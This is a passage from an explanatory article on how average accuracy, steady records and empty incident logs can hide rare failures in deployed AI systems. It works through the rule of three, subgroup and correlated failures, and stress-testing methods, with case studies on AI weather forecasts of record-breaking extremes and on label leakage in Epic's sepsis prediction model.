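# How good average figures can hide fragility in deployed AI systems, and what stress tests reveal

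## What an average, a low variance and a clean incident log leave out

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems rely on summaries, such as the share of answers a system gets right, how steady its results are from month to month, and how many incidents its log contains. They seldom look at individual cases. These summaries can be accurate and still leave out the failures that matter most, because those happen under rare conditions, to a minority of patients or customers, or only when somebody provokes them. The problem is older than AI, and there is research on it in surgery, drug safety and nuclear protection systems. It now also occurs in weather forecasting, medical AI, finance, driverless taxis, Go programs, software agents and chatbots.

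A *headline metric* is the single summary figure people usually use to judge a system, such as average accuracy or crashes per million miles. *Fragility* means that failures become much more frequent or severe when conditions are unusual. A *stress test* deliberately puts a system under rare, extreme or hostile conditions, rather than sampling everyday cases as an ordinary test does.

### How an average absorbs a rare failure

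An average success rate is the sum of the success rates in each condition, weighted by that condition's share of cases. If a condition makes up 1% of cases, a fall in its success rate from 100% to 0% would lower the average by only one percentage point.

Take two systems with invented figures:

| | Share of cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in ordinary cases | 99% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
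| Success in the rare condition | 1% | 40% | 98% |
| Overall success | 100% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary failures per million cases | | 4,950 | 14,850 |
| Rare-condition failures per million cases | | 6,000 | 200 |

A, the fragile system, ranks first because it fails less often in total. But it fails thirty times as often as B in the rare condition, and whether this matters depends on facts that the average does not contain. If a failure in the rare condition does more than about 1.7 times the damage of an ordinary one, B is the better system. B also overtakes A if the rare condition grows from 1% of cases to about 1.7%. At 10%, A scores below 94% while B stays above 98%.

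Real systems can differ in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained one image classifier 50 times and changed only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets, among other things, the network's starting weights. On the standard test the 50 copies scored nearly the same, averaging 75.9% with a spread (standard deviation) of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the spread rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones, so a buyer who picked the copy with the best standard score would have been choosing more or less at random for performance on pixelated images. The effect was much weaker on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, where the spread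 was only about double that on the standard images. Image classifiers have improved a great deal since 2020, but equal scores on ordinary cases still do not guarantee that two systems will perform equally well on other cases.

### What a steady record shows

*Volatility* is how much a measured series varies over time. Analysts usually report it as the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a measurement and the series average. Low volatility shows only that the series was steady under the conditions that occurred during measurement.

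Suppose system A handles 1,000 cases a day, and its rare condition occurs in a single spell of three or four days a year instead of being spread evenly across the year. For months, its daily success rate would stay around 99.5%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points from chance alone. On the first day of the spell, the rate would drop to 40%. That is more than 250 standard deviations below the average, so an analyst who had used the standard deviation to judge how bad a day could get would have practically ruled it out.

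D'Amour and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same problem. They simulated an epidemic with a standard model in which infection spreads at a rate β and each person stays infectious for D days on average. Early infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, a β of 0.3 with ten infectious days and a β of 0.7 with two both give growth of 0.2 a day. Two such pairs fitted the early infections identically but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. Fitting the early curve more carefully would not have helped, because the data could not distinguish between the pairs. Record-breaking weather poses a similar problem for AI forecasts, because their training data contain no example of the new record.

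### Three readings of an empty log

An empty incident log may mean that nothing failed, that the system never met a condition that would make it fail (no exposure), or that it failed and nobody noticed (no detection).

Medicine has long faced this problem. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advise anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Many drug trials exclude by design the patients whom the drug is most likely to harm. Investigators who use checklists and active surveillance find substantially more adverse events than those who wait for reports. When a trial report does not mention adverse effects, Loke and colleagues think it is usually safest to assume that nobody looked for them or recorded them. *Missing data as data* uses burglary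 as an example. Zero reports is decent evidence that burglary is at least rare in a city if the data cover 99% of its population, but not if they cover only 10%.

AI systems add a further difficulty because software often monitors them. An *anomaly* is an event that the monitoring in use flags as unusual, so a confident wrong answer that looks like every other answer will go unflagged. Even a log that does record failures may record them too coarsely. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by braking for nothing or by missing a real danger. In their illustration, 50,000 decisions contain two failures of each kind, but a log that recorded only "four failures" would fit four missed dangers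 equally well. They find that assessors who try to handle such gaps cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Better logging also helps only partly once the car has braked, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. An analyst has to reconstruct that from the data recorded before the intervention.

### The rule of three

In the most favourable case, detection is perfect and the system has passed n tests without a failure. Simple algebra then gives an upper limit on how often it may still fail.

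Call the true failure rate p. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Look for the value at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

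p ≈ 3/n.

Under the *rule of three*, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of test series of that length would include at least one failure.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations that reported no major vascular injuries leading to death or the loss of a limb. The resulting upper limits on the true rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

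Three thousand trials without a failure still leave room for a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, software used a million times a day would fail 1,000 times a day. The gap between the number of tests and the number of uses is often far wider. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets for language models at hundreds to thousands of queries, and deployment at billions of queries a day.

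The rule also applies within subsets of the data. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, notes this for age and gender groups. If 1% of those 3,000 trials fell in the rare condition, there would be only 30 such trials, and the ceiling on the failure rate in that condition would be about 1 in 10.

The 3/n figure is only an upper bound on the failure rate, and the true rate may well be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper bound in later decisions to be safe may backfire. They prefer to combine the clean run with what is already known about the risk. That seems right where there is a track record. For a new kind of system, there may be little prior knowledge to use, and then 3/n at least shows how much the testing alone has ruled out.

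The multiplication is the step most open to doubt. Raising 1 − p to the power n assumes that the failure rate is the same in every trial and that the outcome of one trial doesn't affect the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe the usual justification, which is that demands on the system are rare and that both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. Road testing fits that description badly. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that changing a car's machine-learning components partway through would make the model inapplicable, since the early miles would then belong to a different system. The trials must also resemble actual use for the bound to apply outside testing.

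Failures also tend to cluster, because a system that gets into a bad situation often stays in it for a while. Salako and Zhao model this with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure on one trial is followed by a failure on the next. If λ equals p, the trials are independent and the rule of three holds. If λ is 1, every trial repeats the result of the first, so the chance of a clean run is 1 − p regardless of its length, and 3,000 clean tests are no more informative than one. Values in between are more realistic. With λ at 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average. Under their formula, a system that fails 1 time in 1,000 then has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, compared with 5% if the trials were independent. The ceiling on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100.

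### Five things a summary can hide

An average can hide poor performance on a subgroup, which is any part of the cases, labelled or not, where performance can differ from the average. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a skin-condition classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Accuracy within some skin types varied more between versions than overall accuracy did. Chance could explain the extra variation for most types, but for one type, which made up about a fifth of the test images, it looked more systematic, though they treat that finding as exploratory. Subgroup failures usually occur every day at a steady rate, so waiting longer doesn't reveal them, and someone has to split the results by subgroup to find them.

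*A rare condition* is an unusual circumstance that may affect every case at once. It can be absent from months of data and then be present in all of today's, so its weight in a yearly average is a poor guide to how much it will matter on the day it occurs.

*Inconsistency across repeated runs.* Many AI systems, including language models, choose their outputs partly at random, so the same request can succeed today and fail tomorrow. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a given query produces a harmful response. They found many queries for which it was small but above zero, including some that the model refused on most attempts. A query with a 1% probability of producing a harmful response will pass a single-run test 99 times out of 100, but if it is run 300 times, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 95%.

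Correlated failures share a cause, so they happen together. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each vehicle might break down on one day in a thousand. If the breakdowns are independent, about one vehicle stops each day, and ten stopping on the same day would be extremely rare. If they share a cause, the whole fleet stops on one day in a thousand. The average is one stoppage a day in both cases, but only the second fleet can block a city, as a robotaxi fleet did during a blackout in San Francisco.

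An *adversary* is a person or program that chooses inputs to make the system fail. An average weights each kind of input by how often it normally occurs, so it no longer predicts the failure rate when an adversary who finds a one-in-a-million weakness can use it every time. In a theoretical analysis of simple neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues showed that a small shift in the inputs, chosen against one particular network, could roughly triple that network's error while barely affecting a second network trained on the same data with different random numbers. Before the attack, the two networks had indistinguishable error rates.

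To address several of these gaps, people use *worst-case performance*, the result on the hardest condition, subgroup or opponent tested. It can miss worse results in cases that nobody tested.

### Three ways to build a stress test

Testers who use *fixed scenarios* prepare one set of difficult cases and test every system on it, as with the pixelated images.

Testers can use importance sampling to estimate how often a system would fail in use. They sample rare, dangerous conditions far more often than they really occur, then scale the results back to match the conditions' true frequency.

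In an active search for failures, an algorithm keeps changing the conditions until the system fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this falsification.

The choice between them depends on what a tester wants to know. A fixed set allows fair comparison but covers only what its designers thought of. Weighted sampling yields a failure rate, provided that the assumed frequencies are right, and those are hard to check for rare events. A search can prove that a failure exists without showing how common it is. If it finds no failure, the result is as hard to interpret as a clean log. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, an introduction to these methods, lists how sure anyone can be of a system's safety in that case as an open question. Concentrating on hard cases is also not always better than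 ordinary exposure. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, used proof-of-concept statistical models to compare tests built from high-risk driving scenarios with the simple accumulation of miles, and found that neither was better in all circumstances.

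## AI weather forecasts: better on average, worse on record-breaking events

Conventional weather forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion starting from the best available estimate of the current weather. AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, without using those equations. On average, they now match or beat the leading physics-based models for many variables. Researchers disagree about whether this holds for weather more extreme than anything in the training data, and much of the disagreement is about how to score a forecast.

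### How the models learn and how people score them

Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. FourCastNet, an early AI model, takes 20 atmospheric variables on a global grid and predicts their values six hours later. During training, an algorithm compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the network to reduce the error. To forecast five days ahead, the network runs 20 times, using each output as the next input. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that such models, once trained, run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as conventional ones.

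Weather centres already use AI models operationally, as Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based forecasts are the usual benchmark, has built its own AI system, AIFS.

The usual headline metric is the *root mean square error* (RMSE). An analyst takes the difference between forecast and actual value at every place and time, squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root:

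RMSE = √( Σ w · (forecast − actual)² / Σ w )

The weight w accounts for the smaller area of grid cells near the poles. Many AI models also train on squared error, so they learn to minimise a quantity close to the one later used to rank them.

### Why squared error favours smooth forecasts

Suppose the temperature in a town next week will be either 30 or 40 degrees, and both are equally likely. The squared errors are:

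| Forecast | If it turns out 30 | If it turns out 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 35 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 40 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The best-scoring forecast is 35, a temperature that will certainly not occur. If the local record is 38, this forecast falls below it, even though there is a 50% chance of a new record.

The same holds for any uncertain quantity Y with mean μ and variance σ². The expected squared error of a forecast x is

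E[(x − Y)²] = (x − μ)² + σ².

The choice of forecast x doesn't affect the variance of the outcomes, σ², so expected squared error is lowest when x is the mean. With a 10% chance of 40 degrees and a 90% chance of 30, the best forecast by this measure would be 31. Some models are trained on absolute error instead, which favours the median, 30 in this example.

Small uncertainties about today's weather grow into widely different outcomes, so averaging over them flattens the peaks. A single run of a physics-based model computes one possible course of the weather, so it forecasts 30 or 40 rather than 35. If it forecast each half the time but matched the actual weather only by chance, it would get the frequency of hot days right, but its mean squared error would be 50, twice that of always forecasting 35. Some of the AI models' lead in RMSE may therefore come from forecasting closer to the average.

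### The records of 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether AI models still forecast better than physics-based models when the weather goes beyond the training data. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, the training period of almost all the AI models. They counted any value beyond these in 2020 as a record, so an unusually mild January day could be a heat record.

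The test data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate weather events is much smaller, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells. Heat records made up only about 0.09% of the combinations of place and time in the test. If a model's RMSE were 2 degrees and its error on heat records rose from 2 to 6 degrees, its overall RMSE would rise only from 2.00 to 2.01.

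The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four produce a single forecast without probabilities. Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), but Pangu-Weather did not. All three AI models beat HRES on wind speed at nearly every lead time.

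The order reversed for record-breaking events, with HRES having the lowest error for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2018, in different seasons and a wide range of climate zones.

The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They forecast heat records as too cool and cold records as too warm, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft cap near its most extreme value in the training data. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly, and its error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew. The AI models also predicted too few records. Different AI models tended to err on the same events, possibly because they share training data.

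Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. But a model that had learned to predict the mean perfectly would also predict too few records. Separating the two explanations requires changing the training data while keeping the rest of the model the same.

### Training a model without strong cyclones

Sun and colleagues did this with FourCastNet and tropical cyclones, whose strength meteorologists rate from Category 1 to Category 5. They trained one version on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For another, they deleted every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, so this roughly removed all storms of Category 3 and above. Because it also removed a quarter of the training data, they trained a control version that lost the same amount at random but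 kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting values.

The test consisted of 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The full version and the control predicted the storms' development fairly well, though both somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong storms did much worse. Its forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hectopascals, whereas the Category 5 threshold in this data is 970. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

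Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows how this could affect a warning. Its winds rose by 140 km/h within 24 hours. Nearly all the forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5, but about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms initially showed Lee weakening. None of these forecasts reached Category 5 within five days, and nothing in the output indicated that they were unreliable.

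In ordinary tests, the versions had similar accuracy on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. They also predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about equally well. Large-scale winds steer cyclones, and those winds are not rare, which helps explain why AI models can predict cyclone tracks very well and still underestimate intensity. All the versions had the same design and training objective, so smoothing alone cannot explain the gap between them.

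Two other versions were trained without strong storms from just one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Both did much better on Category 5 storms in that region than the version trained without any strong tropical storms. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms in the test, the version trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as the one trained on all the data. The model could evidently apply what it had learned in one ocean to another.

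It could not do the same with storms from outside the tropics. All versions had trained on strong ones, some with pressures as low as those of a Category 5 cyclone, but these storms draw their energy from different processes and have different wind patterns, and training on them didn't help. Zhang and colleagues mention a possible parallel in Dubai's record rainfall in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well, perhaps because similar weather had occurred elsewhere. Weather that breaks a local record therefore isn't necessarily out of distribution for a model trained on the whole globe.

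A common proposal is to build more physics into the models. Sun and colleagues checked whether the forecasts respected the balance between pressure and wind that real cyclones approximately obey. Near the storm centre, neither the full version nor the one trained without strong storms did. The full version was no more consistent than the other, so the missing examples look like the main cause of the failure. The experiment covers one kind of weather and one fairly old model, chosen partly because retraining a newer one 25 times would have cost too much. The researchers expect other models that learn the same way to share the weakness, but they did not test any.

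### The forecaster's dilemma

In the table of 30- and 40-degree forecasts, a forecaster who always predicts 40 scores 50 on average, twice as bad as the forecaster who predicts 35. But if a reviewer looks only at the days that reached 40, the first forecaster scores a perfect 0 and the second scores 25. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Judging only the cases in which an extreme occurred rewards people and models that predict extremes too often, because their false alarms aren't counted.

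The main comparison on records has this weakness, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so they ran a second test that selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. It used only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for operational use predicted a record, whether or not one followed, so false alarms counted. HRES still performed better, though on far fewer cases.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, question what can be inferred from errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken. Suppose the temperature will be 31, 33, 35, 37 or 39 degrees with equal probability. The ideal mean forecast is 35. On days that exceed 36, the actual temperature averages 38, so the forecast is 3 degrees too low. On days that exceed 38, it is 4 degrees too low. The error grows because the analyst selects more extreme outcomes, even though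 the forecast stays the same and has no cap.

They also revisited the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid and found that the temperature ranking depended on which data set was treated as the truth. Most grid cells contain no thermometer, so researchers check forecasts against either ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate from which HRES starts. In the 1,716 cases where both GraphCast and HRES predicted a heat record two days ahead, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 degrees versus 1.31), while HRES had the smaller error against the analysis (0.90 versus 1.09). Zhang and colleagues had used the analysis for their like-for-like comparison of the two kinds of model, which probably helps HRES somewhat. The wind ranking depended less on the reference data. For the wind records that occurred, HRES had the lowest error under every combination of reference data, although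 results were less consistent in the cases where both models predicted a wind record.

### Missed records and false alarms

Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, who led the *Science Advances* paper, compared HRES with three AI models on the records of 2022. They started all the models from the same ECMWF analysis and tested them in the same way. When they counted only cases in which a record occurred, HRES generally did better again. When they used a version of squared error that covers the whole region beyond the record, including false alarms, HRES did worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

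Their counts of misses and false alarms explain the reversal. The table gives these counts per 100 records that actually occurred, for HRES and for Aurora, the AI model with the lowest share of false alarms among its record forecasts. It combines forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Type of record | HRES: missed | HRES: false alarms | Aurora: missed | Aurora: false alarms | False alarms per miss at which the two are equal |
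|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 47 | 99 | 73 | 11 | 3.3 |
| Cold | 49 | 43 | 65 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Wind | 62 | 62 | 90 | 5 | 2.0 |

For every 100 heat records, HRES correctly predicts 26 more than Aurora but also raises 88 more false alarms. HRES is therefore the better choice if missing a heat record does more than about 3.3 times the damage of a false alarm, and Aurora is better otherwise. For a service that warns of dangerous heat, a miss could easily do more damage than that. The squared-error score that favoured the AI models instead penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that such a score may not suit users for whom a miss is the worse mistake.

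This calculation takes each forecast at face value, but a user can learn to correct for a model that regularly forecasts too mildly. If records have often followed when a model predicted 36 degrees, another forecast of 36 from that model is a warning. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, measured how much information the forecasts contain once such biases are corrected. They used the 2020 data to convert each model's single forecasts into probabilities, requiring only that a higher forecast never imply a lower outcome. After this correction, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable, type of record and lead time they examined. The result is an upper limit because they fitted the correction on the same data they used for scoring. In a smaller trial with Pangu-Weather, they fitted the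 correction on earlier years, and the model's ranking against HRES was largely unchanged for moderate extremes.

A 2024 study by Olivetti and Messori, reviewed by Biegert and colleagues, also found AI models marginally better than physics-based models on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. These extremes are moderate enough that the training data contain many examples, so the models could still fail on rarer, more extreme ones.

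### Forecasts that give probabilities

An *ensemble* is a set of many forecasts for the same moment, so there is no need to choose between 35 and 40. The share of forecasts that exceed a threshold is used as the probability of exceeding it. In the example, half the forecasts would show 30 degrees and half 40, correctly giving a 50% chance of a record.

The *Brier score* rates such probabilities by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over all days, a constant 50% scores 0.25 on average and a constant 100% scores 0.5. Exaggerating the extreme no longer improves the score, and neither does smoothing it away. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have trouble with records too, because the ensembles learn from the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 tested this, and their results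 for heat mostly suggest the opposite.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for 2022 from two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for heat records were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

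Many weather services correct their raw ensembles statistically before issuing a forecast. A standard correction cut the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, about as low as the AI models' misses, but the AI models still had better Brier scores. Part of the AI models' apparent advantage therefore comes from comparing them with an uncorrected physics-based ensemble.

The choice of reference data also mattered here. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Results against ERA5 were mixed. To resolve this, Wessel and colleagues used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI ensembles again did better than the physics-based one. Even so, about half of the station records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

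Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, using thresholds at the old record and progressively beyond it. Measured against the ERA5 reanalysis, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold at the record itself, and their advantage on heat generally grew as the threshold became more extreme. On wind, one was worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout, and two others lost their advantage on the most extreme winds at longer lead times.

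A better score for heat records did not always mean a better forecast when a record fell. Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble by 21% on a score that covers only temperatures beyond the record. About 99% of that gain came from cases in which no record occurred and the model had correctly given one a low probability. When heat records did fall, its full range of forecasts scored 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. When cold went far beyond the old record, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one.

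There is also little evidence about the most extreme heat. Only 28 combinations of place and time beat the old heat record by at least two standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in that month's maximum, and several may belong to the same heatwave. Many of the year's local records may also have resembled weather from other places in the training data, which was enough to keep some forecasts from failing in the cyclone experiment. To find out how AI ensembles handle weather without any such precedent, researchers would have to withhold extremes from their training, as in the cyclone experiment. Wessel and colleagues recommend such experiments.

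## Medical AI: good overall scores, failing patient groups

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals use software that scans patient records and alerts staff when sepsis looks likely. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the health-records company Epic Systems released in 2018, is one of the most widely used. It regularly scores every patient from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

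No single measurement can settle whether and when a patient developed sepsis, so researchers have to choose among several definitions, some of which depend on what doctors ordered. Much of the disagreement about the model comes from this choice.

### Alerts, misses and false alarms

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospital. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and 7% of the stays involved sepsis. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Per 1,000 stays, that works out roughly as follows:

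| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 169 | 192 |
| No alert | 47 | 761 | 808 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, here 23 of 70, or 33%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 23 of 192, or 12%. Plain accuracy would hide both problems. The model classifies 784 of the 1,000 stays correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would get 930 right.

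Sensitivity and PPV both change with the threshold, but the usual headline metric, the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), covers all thresholds. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (here 169 of 930, or 18%) at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect scores would give 1. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. The stays in the table form 65,100 pairs of one with sepsis and one without, and at that AUC the model would rank about 41,000 of the pairs correctly.

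Unlike AUC, PPV depends on how common the disease is. If only 2% of stays involved sepsis, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would give a PPV below 4%.

The result was substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers said he didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A billing code can show that a hospital charged for treating sepsis, but not the hour the sepsis began.

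### Predictions made after treatment began

The first version of the model was prone to what researchers call label leakage. It used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the patient's score. If the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis hours later, an evaluator would count the high score as a correct early prediction, even though the doctor had already suspected sepsis.

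Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. For each stay they took the highest score before a cut-off point, and they then moved the cut-off earlier:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
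| Until the first sign of treatment, if earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays. With the earliest cut-off, a patient with an alert was therefore no more likely to develop sepsis than a patient picked at random. The cut-off mattered so much because in 85% of the sepsis cases, a sign of treatment appeared before the patient met the formal criteria. Kamran and colleagues counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs of treatment.

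These orders are an imperfect guide to what a doctor was thinking, since a blood culture can be a routine precaution. An earlier cut-off also leaves less data on each patient, which may explain part of the fall. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, know of one study that found a possible improvement in outcomes. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began. But the researchers identified sepsis patients by billing codes, so the death rate would also have fallen if staff had started to notice milder cases.

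### A better second version

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Version 1 had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, roughly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2's AUC fell by no more than 0.03 in any system. This is good evidence that the new version depends much less on what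 doctors have already done.

Most alerts would still be false. With each hospital's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the share of alerts that were correct (PPV) ranged from 13% to 26%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, and a PPV of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of only 0.85 but a PPV of 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or flood its staff with alerts.

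These figures miss some sepsis cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers' definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis doctors never recognised or treated were counted as not having it. If the model missed those cases too, its answer would have counted as correct.

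Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at a health system in the northeastern US without showing clinicians the scores, so they could not react to them. Across 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.89. But about two thirds of these visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, and fewer than 0.3% of those people had sepsis. Ranking a seriously ill patient above someone well enough to go home raises the AUC, but doctors need little help with that comparison. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three quarters of all sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75.

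Their check for label leakage is less reassuring than their conclusion that performance did not drop significantly when they counted only scores from before treatment. The definition of sepsis that gave the 0.89 sets its start at the first culture or antibiotic, and they had already discarded all later scores, so cutting off the scores at orders for cultures or antibiotics could change very little. When they cut off the scores at the first lactate order instead, the AUC fell to 0.75. But a second measure, which reflects the share of alerts that are correct across different thresholds, improved, so this cut-off may also have changed the mix of patients.

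### Chest drains in images of collapsed lungs

Signs of treatment in an image can also reveal the diagnosis. A lung collapses when air gets between it and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The drain is visible on an X-ray, so a model trained on labelled X-rays can score well by detecting drains, most of which belong to patients whose collapsed lung a doctor has already found. The model may then miss patients who still need a diagnosis, because they don't have a drain.

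*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) describes the general problem. *Hidden stratification* means that a single label covers several kinds of case that differ in appearance and medical importance, and a model can perform very differently on each. "Lung cancer", for instance, covers tumours of different density in different parts of the lung. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

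For AUC, the arithmetic is exact. Suppose a share q of the collapsed-lung images shows a drain, and evaluators compare both kinds with the same set of images without a collapsed lung. Then

overall AUC = q × (AUC with drain) + (1 − q) × (AUC without drain).

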